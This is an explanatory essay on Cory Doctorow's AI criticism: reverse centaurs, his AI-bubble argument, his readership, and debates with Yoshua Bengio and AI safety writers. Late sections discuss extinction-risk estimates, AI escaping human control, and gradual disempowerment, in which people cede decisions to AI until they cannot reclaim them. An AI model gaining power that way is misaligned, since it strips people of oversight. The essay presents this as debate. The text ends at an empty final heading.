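# Cory Doctorow's AI skepticism in Pluralistic: its readers, influence and critics

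## Pluralistic, its claims about AI and the size of its audience

Pluralistic is a blog and newsletter that Cory Doctorow writes almost every day. Doctorow is a science fiction novelist, journalist and activist who spent 19 years at Boing Boing, one of the best-known early group blogs, and he advises the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organization. Many people who have never read him know his word "enshittification", which describes how online platforms get worse as their owners extract value, first from users and then from business customers. He published a book of that name in October 2025. His usual subjects are monopoly, copyright, privacy and labor, and most of his writing about AI stems from them.

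In *Six years of Pluralistic*, Doctorow counted more than 1,500 posts since he started the site on 19 February 2020. An edition usually has a long essay under a collage he made, followed by a few links and a list of things he blogged on the same date in earlier years. He reformats the text, largely by hand, as a plain email, a Medium post, a Tumblr post and threads on Mastodon and Twitter. He planned to leave Twitter once he had his own Bluesky server, and by April 2026 Bluesky had replaced Twitter in the list of channels at the foot of each post. A Creative Commons license lets anyone republish the essays, even commercially, if they credit him and link back. He draws on many of the essays for his books, including *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, which came out in June 2026.

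### Centaurs, reverse centaurs and the AI salesman

The book's title comes from terms that Doctorow took from automation theory and was already using on the blog in February 2021. A centaur is a person who chooses to use a machine as an assistant, as a driver uses a car. A reverse centaur is a person whose employer makes them assist a machine, working at its pace and often taking the blame for its errors.

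Doctorow (2025), in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, used the terms to explain why some people love AI tools and others find them hellish. One of his examples is a freelance writer whose name appeared on a newspaper supplement's summer reading list full of books that a chatbot had invented. The writer had produced nearly all of the 64-page supplement, which would once have taken dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. Doctorow did not know whether anyone had ordered him to use AI, but thought one writer could not have met that workload without it. The other example is Doctorow himself, also a freelance writer. He wanted to quote a podcast but could not remember which one, so he ran 30 hours of audio through a free transcription program on his laptop, searched the text and checked the quote against the recording. The difference between the two cases was who had decided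 how the writer would use AI.

Doctorow's fullest account of what this means for employment is *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington that he published on Pluralistic on 5 December 2025. He imagines two ways a hospital might buy software that looks for tumors. In the first, the hospital tells its radiologists to keep reading x-rays as before, and to look again whenever the software flags something they may have missed. They read 98 images a day instead of 100, and find more cancers. Doctorow, who has cancer himself, says he would be delighted. But this version makes radiology more expensive, and he doubts that anyone is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI companies to do that.

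Doctorow thinks investors are paying for the second version. In it, a salesman tells the hospital's chief executive to fire nine tenths of the radiologists, which saves $20 million a year. The hospital pays $10 million of that to the AI company and keeps the rest. The remaining radiologists check the software's diagnoses and sign them. If one radiologist normally reads 100 images a day and the number of images stays the same, each remaining radiologist must check about 1,000 a day, or one every 29 seconds of an eight-hour shift. When the software misses a tumor, the radiologist who signed the diagnosis takes the blame. Doctorow calls this role an "accountability sink", a phrase he borrows from the writer Dan Davies.

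Doctorow invented these figures and offers no hospital's accounts to support them. They illustrate his point that if a hospital pays for the software out of wages, it has to stop paying somebody. He also expects bad results because of what he calls automation blindness, people's inability to stay alert for things that almost never happen. Airport screeners are very good at spotting water bottles, which they see all day, but poor at spotting the guns that government testers carry through checkpoints. Radiologists who check software that is nearly always right face the same problem, as do programmers who review AI-written code. Doctorow describes a program that calls on a nonexistent software library with a plausible name. Attackers can guess the name and publish a malicious library under it. An experienced programmer might notice, but experienced programmers are first in line to be replaced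 because they are expensive.

Doctorow repeats in post after post, with small variations, that AI cannot do a worker's job, but a salesman can persuade the boss to fire the worker anyway and put in software that will fail at it. The point about salesmen is more secure, because an employer can be talked into a bad purchase whatever the state of the technology. The claim that AI cannot do the job needs checking against each new generation of software, and Doctorow's evidence for it dates from 2025. His politics also depend on that claim. He grants that if AI made radiology cheap and plentiful, a patient could reasonably feel sorry for America's 32,000 radiologists and still favor the AI. Patients and radiologists share an interest only if the AI product is worse. According to the University of Washington's announcement for the lecture, *Neuroscience, AI, and Society* (2025), critics help the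 salesman if they fail to distinguish between an AI that can do the job and a salesman who says it can.

### The bubble and what it leaves behind

Doctorow uses the stock market to explain why companies spend so much on AI that does not work as promised. Investors pay more for a company they expect to grow. By his figures, at the time of the lecture the market valued each dollar of earnings at about $10 for Target, a mature retailer, and $36 for Amazon. If investors decided that Amazon had stopped growing and valued it like Target, it would lose about 72% of its market value even if its sales did not fall. Amazon could also no longer use its shares so freely to buy other companies or pay its best staff. Firms that already dominate their markets therefore need a new story about growth every few years, and Doctorow places AI in a series of such stories with video, cryptocurrency and the metaverse.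 For AI, he cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $13 trillion and reads it as a promise to replace workers and split their wages between the employer and the AI company.

He then argued that the economics of AI cannot work. Amazon and other early internet companies also lost money for years, but each new customer brought them closer to profit. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, Doctorow (2025) maintained that AI companies lose more money with every customer and that each generation of models costs far more than the last. He also objected to circular deals. In his telling, Microsoft gave OpenAI free use of its servers, OpenAI reported this as a $10 billion investment, and Microsoft booked $10 billion in revenue when OpenAI used the servers. To show how much revenue AI companies need, he cited a *Wall Street Journal* article in which an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia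 put the required sales at $800 billion over the life of the present data centers and chips, and the consultancy Bain put the sector's break-even at $2 trillion by 2030.

These figures show how much has to go right for investors to get their money back, but they don't show that investors won't. Doctorow is more certain. When a student at Cornell asked him in September 2025 what could be done about the crash, he replied that it was already locked in and that the only useful thing was to burst the bubble sooner, before more debt piled up. He gives no date for the crash, but his certainty seems at odds with the opening of the Washington lecture, where he tells the audience that nobody can predict the future and that he does not try.

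Doctorow is more cheerful about what will follow the crash than his reputation suggests. He sorts bubbles by what they leave behind. WorldCom, a telecommunications company, defrauded investors on a huge scale, but its fiber-optic cable survived and now carries his home internet connection. He expects cryptocurrency to leave almost nothing, but he groups AI with WorldCom. He foresees cheap second-hand graphics chips for climate scientists and effects artists, programmers who are good at applied statistics, and small open models that run on ordinary computers and can transcribe speech, describe images or summarize documents. He already runs one on his laptop to catch typos. If such tools had arrived without the investment mania, he says, people would have called them plug-ins and been mildly pleased. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) similarly concluded from the book that the technology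 will outlast the bubble in some form, so people should start demanding a say in it now.

Doctorow expects most big AI models to vanish because nobody will find it worthwhile to keep the data centers running. By then, he predicts, the workers they replaced will have retired or retrained, so their work will go undone. He compares AI to asbestos that a society is packing into its own walls.

Doctorow also uses this diagnosis to decide which criticisms of AI to ignore. Deepfakes, election disinformation and machine-made art may do harm, he argues, but they earn so little that banning them would not worry investors. He jokes that all the commercial illustrators in the world earn less than one OpenAI campus spends on kombucha. He therefore judges a criticism by whether it could help deflate the bubble, which campaigns against these uses would not do. He applies the same test to the fear that AI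 will destroy humanity.

### Superintelligence and "The real AI fight"

Doctorow (2026) called worry about the arrival of intelligent machines "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy" in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, which he wrote after a public debate with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He had already laid out the reasoning in *The real AI fight* on 27 November 2023, days after OpenAI removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back.

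Commentators described that episode as a battle between two movements, effective altruism and effective accelerationism. Effective altruism is a broad movement about doing the most good, but Doctorow uses the name for those of its members who fear that AI could kill or enslave everyone and who want safety measures first. Effective accelerationists want to build AI faster and trust the market to control it. Doctorow argues that both camps start from the same belief: if developers keep adding data and computing power to a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next), it will one day wake up and then far surpass humans. He thinks this is like breeding faster and faster horses and expecting a locomotive. The two sides look almost the same to anyone who rejects that belief.

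He credits the writer Molly White with identifying the real opposition as the people who study harms that AI already does, such as biased algorithms and hidden, badly paid labor. Talk of a future superintelligence draws attention away from those harms and flatters the product. Doctorow calls this "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into nightmares. In the 2025 lecture he argued that saying AI could end the world suggests that it might also earn a great deal of money. He added that a ban on turning people into paperclips (the stock example of a superintelligence pursuing a pointless goal) would cost the industry nothing, because no company expects any income from doing so.

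Doctorow fairly observes that the two quarreling camps share a premise and that frightening claims can help sell a product, but neither point shows that the premise is false. His comparison with the horse and the locomotive is meant to show that, but it assumes what it needs to prove, that a better language model can only ever be more of the same. He also conflates consciousness with ability, though a program need not be aware of anything to outdo people at many tasks. Doctorow is right that a rule against paperclips would cost nothing, but a rule against training larger models would not be free.

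In the same 2023 post, Doctorow calls himself a materialist, someone who thinks his mind is the product of physics and chemistry, and accepts that people might one day build something that does what a mind does. He also praises the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a small nonprofit, for using a language model to pull the names and roles of police officers out of wrongful conviction files in New Orleans. His main worries about AI at the time were the climate impact of data centers and unfair automated decisions. The post doesn't mention a bubble, which had become the center of his case by 2025.

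### How many people read it

Nobody, including Doctorow, knows how many people read Pluralistic. At the end of 2024, he explained in *Proud to be a blockhead* that he could not list his most popular pieces of the year. The site has no analytics, logs or tracking, he wrote, so he cannot tell who visits or what they read. His newsletter software counts subscribers, but he has never looked at the count and has turned off notifications about people joining or leaving. He also ignores the counters on Tumblr, Twitter, Medium and Mastodon. Adding up these counts would not give the number of readers, since one person can follow him in several places without reading him in any of them, and the license allows copies that his counters would miss.

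In February 2026 Doctorow complained that Microsoft had bounced thousands of his messages to Hotmail and Outlook addresses over the previous year. This is a hint about the size of his email list, but the messages could have been addressed to thousands of subscribers or to a few hundred over several weeks of near-daily mailings.

Crowdfunding gives firmer numbers about a narrower group. Doctorow sold the audiobook, ebook and hardcover of his AI book through a 21-day Kickstarter campaign that opened on 14 May 2026 with a goal of $10,000. With 19 days left, PledgeBox's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, a campaign tracking page, showed $59,908 from 1,728 backers, about $35 each. An earlier audiobook campaign took over $49,000 on its first day and about $276,000 in all, according to Doctorow's account in Publishers Weekly's *Audiobooks Without Audible*. The AI book therefore opened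 at roughly the earlier pace, but two days of pledges are a poor basis for projecting a final total, because the most devoted fans tend to pay first. The earlier success also took unusual effort. Doctorow spent three days emailing some 14,000 people who had once written to him about his novel *Little Brother*, then messaged his mutual followers on Twitter one by one. Both campaigns measure willingness to pay for a book by Doctorow. They miss readers who are content with the free essays, and they include admirers of his fiction who may not care about AI.

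Programmers probably make up a large part of Doctorow's audience. Michael Lynch's *The Most Popular Blogs of Hacker News in 2025* ranks personal blogs by the votes their posts received on Hacker News, a link-sharing forum popular with software developers. Pluralistic is not in the top six. Simon Willison, who writes about using language models and tries new tools as they come out, came first for the third year running. The second-place blog received 10,813 votes.

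The method probably works against Doctorow. Lynch counts a submission only if it reaches 20 points, so a writer who publishes nearly every day gets no credit for modestly liked posts. Willison notes in *The most popular blogs of Hacker News in 2025* that the ranking also depends on a list of personal blogs that Lynch keeps by hand. Much of Pluralistic is political, and Hacker News users often flag political stories off the front page. They did this in 2025 to a post by the security journalist Brian Krebs, who still finished fourth. The ranking covers only one forum, and few of the illustrators, nurses or delivery drivers Doctorow writes about are likely to vote there.

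Doctorow's books might reach more people, but he gives no sales figures. In February 2026 he called his recent run of books the most successful of his career, which spans more than 30 books. Two of the books he had just named were not yet out, so he can hardly have meant copies sold.

Doctorow would rather judge Pluralistic by the replies and emails he gets, what other bloggers write about it, and the arguments it starts on Reddit, Metafilter, Slashdot and Hacker News. He says he writes first to work out his own thinking and then to influence other people's.

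## How the "reverse centaur" argument reached the press, labor and antitrust advocates

### From warehouses to chatbots

Doctorow wrote *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI* on 17 February 2021 in response to a *Financial Times* column in which Sarah O'Connor explained why she had stopped being optimistic about automation. Warehouse robots can carry heavy loads all day, but they are bad at picking up objects as different as a garbage can and a bag of plaster, so people do the picking at a speed the robots set. A worker who walks around the warehouse picks about 100 items an hour, while one in an automated system picks more than 300. Doctorow's other example was Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that companies use to hire online pieceworkers for tasks software can't do.

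The post names unionization as a remedy and ends with a line Doctorow has repeated ever since, that what matters about a technology is who it does things for and who it does them to. It doesn't mention chatbots or a bubble.

His definition of a centaur has changed, though. In 2021 it meant a human and a machine who together do more than either could alone, such as a grandmaster with chess software. In *Cory Doctorow: AI bubbles, bosses and sci-fi* (2026), an interview with the British left-wing magazine Red Pepper, he defined it by whether the person chose the tool. This newer definition is about control rather than performance, so someone who picks a useless tool is still a centaur.

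Doctorow (2023) also applied the phrase to people whose employers monitor them at home or in their cars. He called those who have to pay for the machine they serve "chickenized" reverse centaurs. The term comes from labor economics, where it describes poultry farmers who have to sell their birds to one of three giant processors.

In September 2025 Doctorow used the phrase to explain chatbots in a column for *Locus*, the trade magazine of the science fiction field, extending it from warehouse pickers and drivers to people who write for a living. Later that month he gave the Nordlander Memorial Lecture at Cornell, where he is a professor-at-large. He called it his first speech about AI. In it he condensed the book he had spent the summer writing on the subject, and used the phrase as part of an argument about monopolies, investors and a coming crash.

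He gave a longer version at the University of Washington on 4 December 2025, in a series run by its Computational Neuroscience Center. The talk sold out, and Doctorow put the text online the next day. Within three days the programmer Simon Willison had quoted the passage about splitting a fired worker's salary between the boss and the AI company. He added no comment, so he evidently thought it worth sharing with his large readership of programmers but may not have agreed with it. The *Guardian* then published an essay version for a general readership, *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*.

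The book followed on 23 June 2026. Kirkus Reviews called it "eye-opening" and lists its American publisher as MCD, an imprint of Farrar, Straus and Giroux. Verso, a left-wing press, also published an edition.

### What reviewers took from the book

Headlines about Doctorow's book in the general press mostly focused on the AI bubble rather than the reverse centaur. Ars Technica ran *How to burst the AI bubble* (2026), Salon used a similar headline, and the Canadian site The Tyee titled its review, by Kilian (2026), *Cory Doctorow Predicts the AI Bubble Will Burst*. The *New York Times* kept the horse imagery, titling Stephen Marche's review of 5 July "Horse Sense", according to *AI Ethics*, a post by Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas. In the *Guardian*, Dorian Lynskey treated the book as an angry, entertaining polemic about economics, according to a summary on the AI news site AInauten.

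A review on the technology site Thurrott, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI by Cory Doctorow*, explained why editors might avoid the phrase. The reviewer recommended the book and thought it better than *Enshittification* at telling people what to do, but called the central term "very much a whiff". He complained that it takes too long to explain and is still not obvious once you understand it, and suggested "pilot" and "autopilot" instead. Other reviews give his complaint some support. Reviewers liked to quote the line about who a gadget does things for and to, which readers can understand without knowing any mythology and which was already in the 2021 post.

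Doctorow gave readers on the left a more political version of the argument in two interviews with the magazine Jacobin. Jacobin summarized the June interview, *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, as saying that asking whether AI can do your job leads nowhere and that the bubble is the real danger. By October, in *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), he was talking about class struggle. He explained that programmers of older AI systems first had to build a model of the subject, such as a chessboard and the rules of chess. Today's developers instead use huge amounts of data and computing power to find statistical patterns, so they can spend money where they once needed someone who understood the subject. Experts have had bargaining power because they know things that people with money don't, and Doctorow thinks financiers love AI because it promises to end that power.

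This argument explains why investors are excited better than it explains why they are wrong. If money can substitute for expertise, then AI can do at least part of an expert's job, which Doctorow usually denies. The argument fits the rest of his case only if investors hope for this substitution but will not get it.

Jacobin has not settled on his view either. Four weeks before the second interview, it published Garrison Lovely's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), which cites Stanford economists' analysis of payroll data showing that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell 16% in just over a year. Doctorow could reply that employers may cut jobs whether or not the software works, and payroll records alone can't show whether it does.

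Antitrust advocates were a natural audience, since Doctorow blames the bubble on monopolists who have run out of room to grow. Anita Jain, who reviewed the book for Washington Monthly, is editorial director of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against concentrated corporate power. She concentrated on the finances, including Doctorow's explanation of how a bank can value AI at $16 trillion. In his account, the bank multiplies America's 32,000 radiologists by an average salary of $360,000 and assumes that employers would pay 80% of the total for software to do the work, which gives $9.2 billion. Repeating this for every other occupation produces the trillions. Jain agreed that the assumptions are absurd, and thought Doctorow had settled the question of superintelligence in two sentences.

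Jain still called the book "a worthwhile read, but not a seminal work" and found *Enshittification* more original. The Open Markets Institute posted the opening of her review on its website, with the claim that AI's real danger lies in inflated economics and concentrated power. That is weak evidence that Doctorow persuaded the institute, because Jain works there and it was already studying the subject. In May, before the book came out, it published a report on how companies such as Meta and Oracle keep data center debt off their balance sheets.

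Legal scholars were more interested in responsibility. In *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, Daniel Solove (2026), who teaches technology law at George Washington University, called the book "provocative and essential". He argued that talk of AI as an uncontrollable monster hides the people who build and deploy it. On the podcast Lawfare Daily, two law professors discussed with Doctorow whether the AI bubble would burst or merely deflate. One of them, Alan Rozenshtein, is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, so Doctorow's audience includes people in the AI industry, which he expects to collapse.

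### A phrase for other people's arguments

Some writers use Doctorow's vocabulary to make their own points. Aaron Gustafson, a web developer, considered "reverse centaur" the most useful thing in the *Guardian* essay and called the arrangement it describes "a liability dump". *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, adopts the phrase but rejects Doctorow's view of the safety movement.

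The historian Ada Palmer used the distinction in an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*. She observed that people who use AI as centaurs often like it, as Neely (2026) recounts in *Centaur or reverse centaur (Asterisk)*. In her example from Bowling Green, Kentucky, a small team used a model to sort 8,000 survey responses that the team could never have read itself. Mark Neely, a consultant in Sydney, then turned the distinction into advice for companies. He thinks many AI projects are presented as help for experts but end up giving them a queue of machine output to check, and he tells managers to decide whether they are designing a job for a centaur or a reverse centaur.

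Neely's advice is sensible, but it changes Doctorow's argument. In 2021, Doctorow wrote that the difference depended on whether workers had a union. Neely leaves the choice to management, and he leaves out the AI bubble. People can evidently find the term "reverse centaur" useful without accepting Doctorow's forecast or politics.

### The EFF connection

Event organizers often introduce Doctorow through the EFF, which can make his views on AI look like the organization's. SXSW London, a festival, billed him under the EFF's name, and the University of Washington told its audience that he "works for" the group. The EFF's profile page, *Cory Doctorow*, gives his title as Special Advisor and lists no duties. An archived copy of the EFF's staff page shows he had the title by December 2022.

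In 2005 Doctorow was the EFF's European affairs coordinator, according to a biography from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. He represented the EFF at WIPO and at technical standards bodies, according to BenBella Books. The EFF now describes him as its former European director.

The speaker profile does not mention AI. It shows Doctorow's long association with the EFF, which gives him credibility on digital rights, but it is not evidence that the EFF endorses his bubble argument.

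### Unions and officials use other words

Organizations that have changed what they do because of Doctorow are much harder to find. Unions and officials often describe the same conditions in their own terms. *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, given to a House subcommittee, describes "bossware" and "algorithmic managers". CWA District 1, a union branch that represents 145,000 communications and other workers, told New York senators in its *Testimony* (2026) about software that monitors tone in call centers. That testimony never mentions Doctorow or reverse centaurs.

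Neither does *Testimony of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (Bedoya, 2025), although he was an obvious candidate. Bedoya, a Federal Trade Commissioner who was contesting his dismissal in court, told Congress that competition between AI and workers was the most important challenge in the field. He asked whether it was fair to make people train their own replacements.

A union at Yale raised concerns even closer to Doctorow's. In *Artificial University*, Local 34-UNITE HERE, which represents 3,933 clerical and technical workers, reported that managers pressed staff to ask the university's chatbot before asking a manager. The union asked who would be responsible if a worker followed the chatbot's advice and made an expensive mistake. Doctorow expects bosses to fire people, but the union described "passive automation", in which the university doesn't replace workers who leave.

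These are only a handful of documents, and a bargaining proposal or court filing somewhere may well use "reverse centaur". But nothing in these documents suggests that the phrase is common in labor or government. A shared preference for collective bargaining doesn't show Doctorow's influence either, since unions were bargaining over new machines long before he wrote about AI.

One of labor's main demands conflicts with Doctorow's analysis. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, wants people to review automated decisions, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). Given what he says about automation blindness, a rule requiring human review could create more reverse centaurs unless it also gives reviewers enough time and the authority to overrule the machine.

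His call to burst the bubble is even harder for some unions to accept, because their members build data centers and would lose work in a crash. Chris Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that data centers accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction spending in July 2026. Electricians, carpenters and plumbers have gained work while the rest of the market shrank. Their unions have fought moratoriums on data centers, and a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI in March. The American Federation of Teachers is working with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to train teachers.

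Writers can also reach Doctorow's view of the bubble independently. Conor Lynch's In These Times article, *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, drew on Anthropic's stock market filing. According to Lynch, the company implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based largely on what knowledge workers earn. That is close to the sales pitch Doctorow described in his lectures.

### Copyright or a union contract

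Doctorow also disagrees with many of the creative workers he wants to help. Writers and artists have sued AI companies for training models on their work, and he thinks this is the wrong fight. He told Red Pepper that governments have expanded copyright for 40 years, and that this has made artists poorer and media companies richer. He expects new rights over AI training to do the same. This is plausible wherever a publisher or studio can require people to sign over a new right to get work.

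But his history is about the expansion of copyright, while the lawsuits rely on rights authors already have. A novelist who kept her copyright might collect damages herself. Solove, who otherwise admires the book, complains that AI companies take people's work and use it to replace them.

Doctorow's alternative is collective bargaining, which he says is the only thing that has ever stopped AI in a creative industry. His example is Hollywood. Bedoya told Congress that the actors' union had won a contract requiring studios to tell actors about digital replicas, get their consent and pay them. Copyright owners would also ask for consent and payment, so the two sides disagree less about the goal than about how to reach it. Bedoya "wholeheartedly" supported protecting the copyrighted work of authors, musicians and artists, and also recommended collective bargaining and a workplace privacy law.

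Hollywood is unusual, however. Most novelists and many illustrators are freelancers, and US labor law gives only employees the right to bargain collectively. Copyright may be a freelancer's only legal claim. Many employees lack a union too. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) puts the share of American workers without one at nearly 90%, but ranks union contracts among the strongest protections available. A database at the University of California, Berkeley contains nearly 100 contract provisions on AI, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

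Some of those protections help workers who are replaced but don't prevent employers from replacing them. NOTUS's *Labor Unions Can't Keep Up With AI* describes a union whose contract requires retraining, severance pay and six months' notice of new technology. The union can also reopen negotiations when AI changes working conditions, but an employer that meets those terms may still adopt the technology.

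## How AI safety writers and AI optimists have answered Doctorow

Many of Doctorow's admirers already shared his distrust of large companies. He has had more trouble persuading people who expect AI to become very powerful, whether they dread or welcome that. On 10 April 2026 he argued with one of them, Yoshua Bengio, at the Bronfman Lecture in Montreal. Bengio shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Astra Taylor, a filmmaker and writer who co-founded the Debt Collective, was also on the panel. The McGill Institute for the Study of Canada (2026) hosted the event, and the Canadian broadcaster CBC released it on 21 April as a radio episode, *Will AI save us or damn us?* (2026).

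By Doctorow's account, Bengio was very certain that AI would soon become superhuman, and said several times that the mere possibility made it irresponsible not to prepare. Bengio started a nonprofit, LawZero, which aims to create an international consortium that would build safe AI as a "digital public good" open to outside inspection. Without something like this consortium, he expects manipulation, surveillance and enough chaos to endanger civilization.

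### The wager

Doctorow thought of Pascal's wager during the debate but didn't mention it on stage. He used it in a post on 16 April, "A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers". Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should try to believe in God, because a believer loses a little if wrong and gains an eternity in heaven if right. Doctorow objected to the AI version by asking how you know when you've lost. By his figures, people had already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to create an intelligent machine, and Sam Altman wanted another $2 trillion to $3 trillion. Elon Musk talked about taking the planets apart to build a shell around the sun and power computers with all its light. Doctorow wrote that if that failed too, a believer could ask for a second sun.

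This is a good joke about Altman and Musk, but it doesn't apply to Bengio. The $1.4 trillion went into building AI, while Bengio wants companies to build it more slowly and spend more on controlling it. If they had taken his advice, the bill would probably have been smaller. Doctorow treats the people who want to summon a god and the people who want to stop them as one group, much as he did in "The real AI fight". His question does apply a little to LawZero, which also plans to build AI. Bengio would also need to say how long a society should keep paying for precautions against something that hasn't happened, but his answer would depend on what each precaution costs, which Doctorow doesn't discuss.

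The second half of the post is friendlier. Doctorow says that he too is terrified of artificial lifeforms that have escaped human control, but the ones he fears are limited liability corporations. He says they corrupt the ways people find out what is true and have captured legislatures, agencies and courts. He wants to replace their products with free, auditable software that no American company can switch off. He warns that Donald Trump could order John Deere to disable another country's tractors, or take Greenland by cutting Denmark off from Office 365, iOS and Android.

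Doctorow therefore proposes a side bet, in which he and Bengio's allies build these public goods now because everyone needs them whatever happens with AI. He argues that beating the corporations may leave nobody with the means to build a superintelligence. He promises that if the danger remains, he will help rally the same engineers against it.

The problem with this offer is that Doctorow has to defeat the corporation first. Bengio wrote in 2024 that credible people inside the leading laboratories thought human-level AI could be only a few years away, and that laws and treaties might take much longer. Someone who believes that can't wait for Doctorow to win. People also wouldn't learn how to control a machine more capable than its makers from a free replacement for Office 365.

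The comparison with corporations also helps Bengio more than Doctorow seems to notice. A corporation is not conscious. People created it, gave it a simple goal and, in Doctorow's view, lost control of it. He therefore already accepts that something artificial can threaten humanity without being conscious. He could reply that a corporation gets its intelligence from its employees and a language model has no such source, but that would make the argument about what the models can do.

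### Why a 1% risk is not a wager

Bengio doesn't appear to have answered the post, but he had addressed the comparison with Pascal's wager two years earlier, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). Pascal's argument relies on an infinite loss, which outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. Bengio argued that the probabilities of an AI catastrophe are not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. He trusted such figures about as much as economists' long-term forecasts and didn't think they should decide policy alone. He has since told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he could not accept even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong.

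Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes the same case at greater length, without mentioning Doctorow. Brennan sees two flaws in Pascal's argument. Many religions promise heaven to their own believers, so the wager gives no reason to choose one god over another, and people reason badly about infinities and minute probabilities. Neither flaw applies to a risk of 10%. When Brennan asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade, they gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%, but never one in a sextillion. Brennan thinks these estimates are too high and would guess perhaps 1%, roughly the share of Americans in prison or jail.

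The arithmetic shows why the label doesn't fit. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion or so people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The 5% in Bengio's survey would make it 400 million. Neither calculation involves infinity or counts people not yet born. One chance in a sextillion, by contrast, comes to about eight trillionths of a death. That number matters only if one adds an enormous future population. With a septillion people, the expected loss rises to a thousand lives. Brennan calls the people who do argue this way about the far future "very silly".

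None of this shows that 1% is the right number, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate one. A precaution is worth only as much as it reduces the risk. A law that cut the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million expected lives. A reader who works in AI safety commented under Brennan's post that one person's influence on the risk may be tiny even if the risk is large enough to matter. That is a reasonable worry for someone choosing a career, but less so for a government, which can change what companies are allowed to build.

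Doctorow's better reply is that the numbers come from unreliable people. In *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, Doctorow (2026) wrote that staff at the big AI companies have terrified themselves, like children telling ghost stories with flashlights under their chins. He thinks this is how a company can hire an enterprise sales team while fretting that its product has a 10% chance of ending humanity. Brennan also worries about groupthink, but would still take notice when the developers of a technology think it might kill everyone, since people who work on malaria vaccines or sodium-ion batteries don't say that.

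Even a reader who attributes nine tenths of a 10% estimate to anxiety is left with Brennan's 1%. For the probability to be really Pascalian, Doctorow needs a strong reason to think the danger is almost impossible. The only one he offers is that better language models can't become anything fundamentally different.

Brennan complains that left-of-center critics of AI risk have borrowed an argument from opponents of climate policy, who wanted to wait for certainty before cutting emissions. This ought to bother Doctorow, who has written a novel about the climate emergency. The comparison isn't perfect, since climate scientists could rely on well-tested physics and AI researchers have nothing as solid, but it shows that uncertainty is a poor reason to do nothing.

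### Reverse centaurs as a safety problem

In July 2026, a longtime fan of Doctorow who had just finished a short course on AI safety posted a review of his book to the Effective Altruism Forum, hoping to start a discussion of it. The reviewer had seen none there or on LessWrong, the other main forum for safety writers. The reviewer praised the book's account of who controls AI today but objected to its certainty about the future. The reviewer also argued that a machine, like a virus, can be dangerous without being conscious, and that a danger can be real even if companies exaggerate it to sell their products. The reviewer disclosed drafting the technical part with a language model.

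The more original suggestion is that reverse centaurs are an early form of what safety researchers call gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, AI gains power without seizing it, because companies, courts and governments hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until people can no longer take the decisions back. Doctorow's radiologist shows how this might begin. The radiologist signs every diagnosis and so appears to be in charge, but with 29 seconds for each scan, has no time to disagree with the software. Radiologists may also lose the skill to disagree. Doctorow's book cites a study in *The Lancet* of doctors who got worse at colonoscopies after they came to rely on AI.

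Doctorow could accept most of this without believing in superintelligence. It gives his labor politics a larger purpose, since a worker with the time and authority to overrule a machine is also a safeguard. He would probably disagree with the reviewer about what happens next. If AI stays as bad as he thinks, institutions that depend on it will fail noticeably and have a reason to stop using it, but if it gets better, they will have less reason to stop and may find it harder.

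### The optimists' complaint

Daniel Miessler, a security specialist who writes about AI, replied to the Washington lecture two days after Doctorow posted it. In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, Miessler (2025) called the reverse centaur idea "phenomenal" and liked the point that employers keep a human around to take the blame. But he thinks the reverse centaur is a temporary stage. Amazon's delivery workers used to drive their own vans. He expects that they will next ride in vans that mostly drive themselves, then help a little with vans that hardly need them, until a robot does the whole job.

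Miessler thinks the jobs are going away for good and that a crash in AI shares won't bring them back. He compares Doctorow to someone in the 1980s telling people not to worry about computers. He believes Doctorow cares about workers but is hurting them, because readers who expect AI to fade won't learn to use it. He also thinks it childish to blame companies for cutting staff, since they exist to make money with as few resources as possible. He would rather Doctorow helped work out how people will live, and what they will trade, once machines can do most labor.

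Miessler is right that the advice depends on the forecast. But he offers no more evidence that AI will take most jobs than Doctorow offers that it can't. He is also unfair to Doctorow, who doesn't expect the old jobs to simply return after a crash, because he thinks the workers will have scattered by then.

Miessler's own forecast that employers will need fewer people every year also makes Doctorow's politics more urgent. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so workers who want a share of the savings should bargain while they are still needed. Learning to use the tools may help one person keep a job for longer, but it doesn't determine who gets the savings when the job disappears.

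### Capability in late 2026

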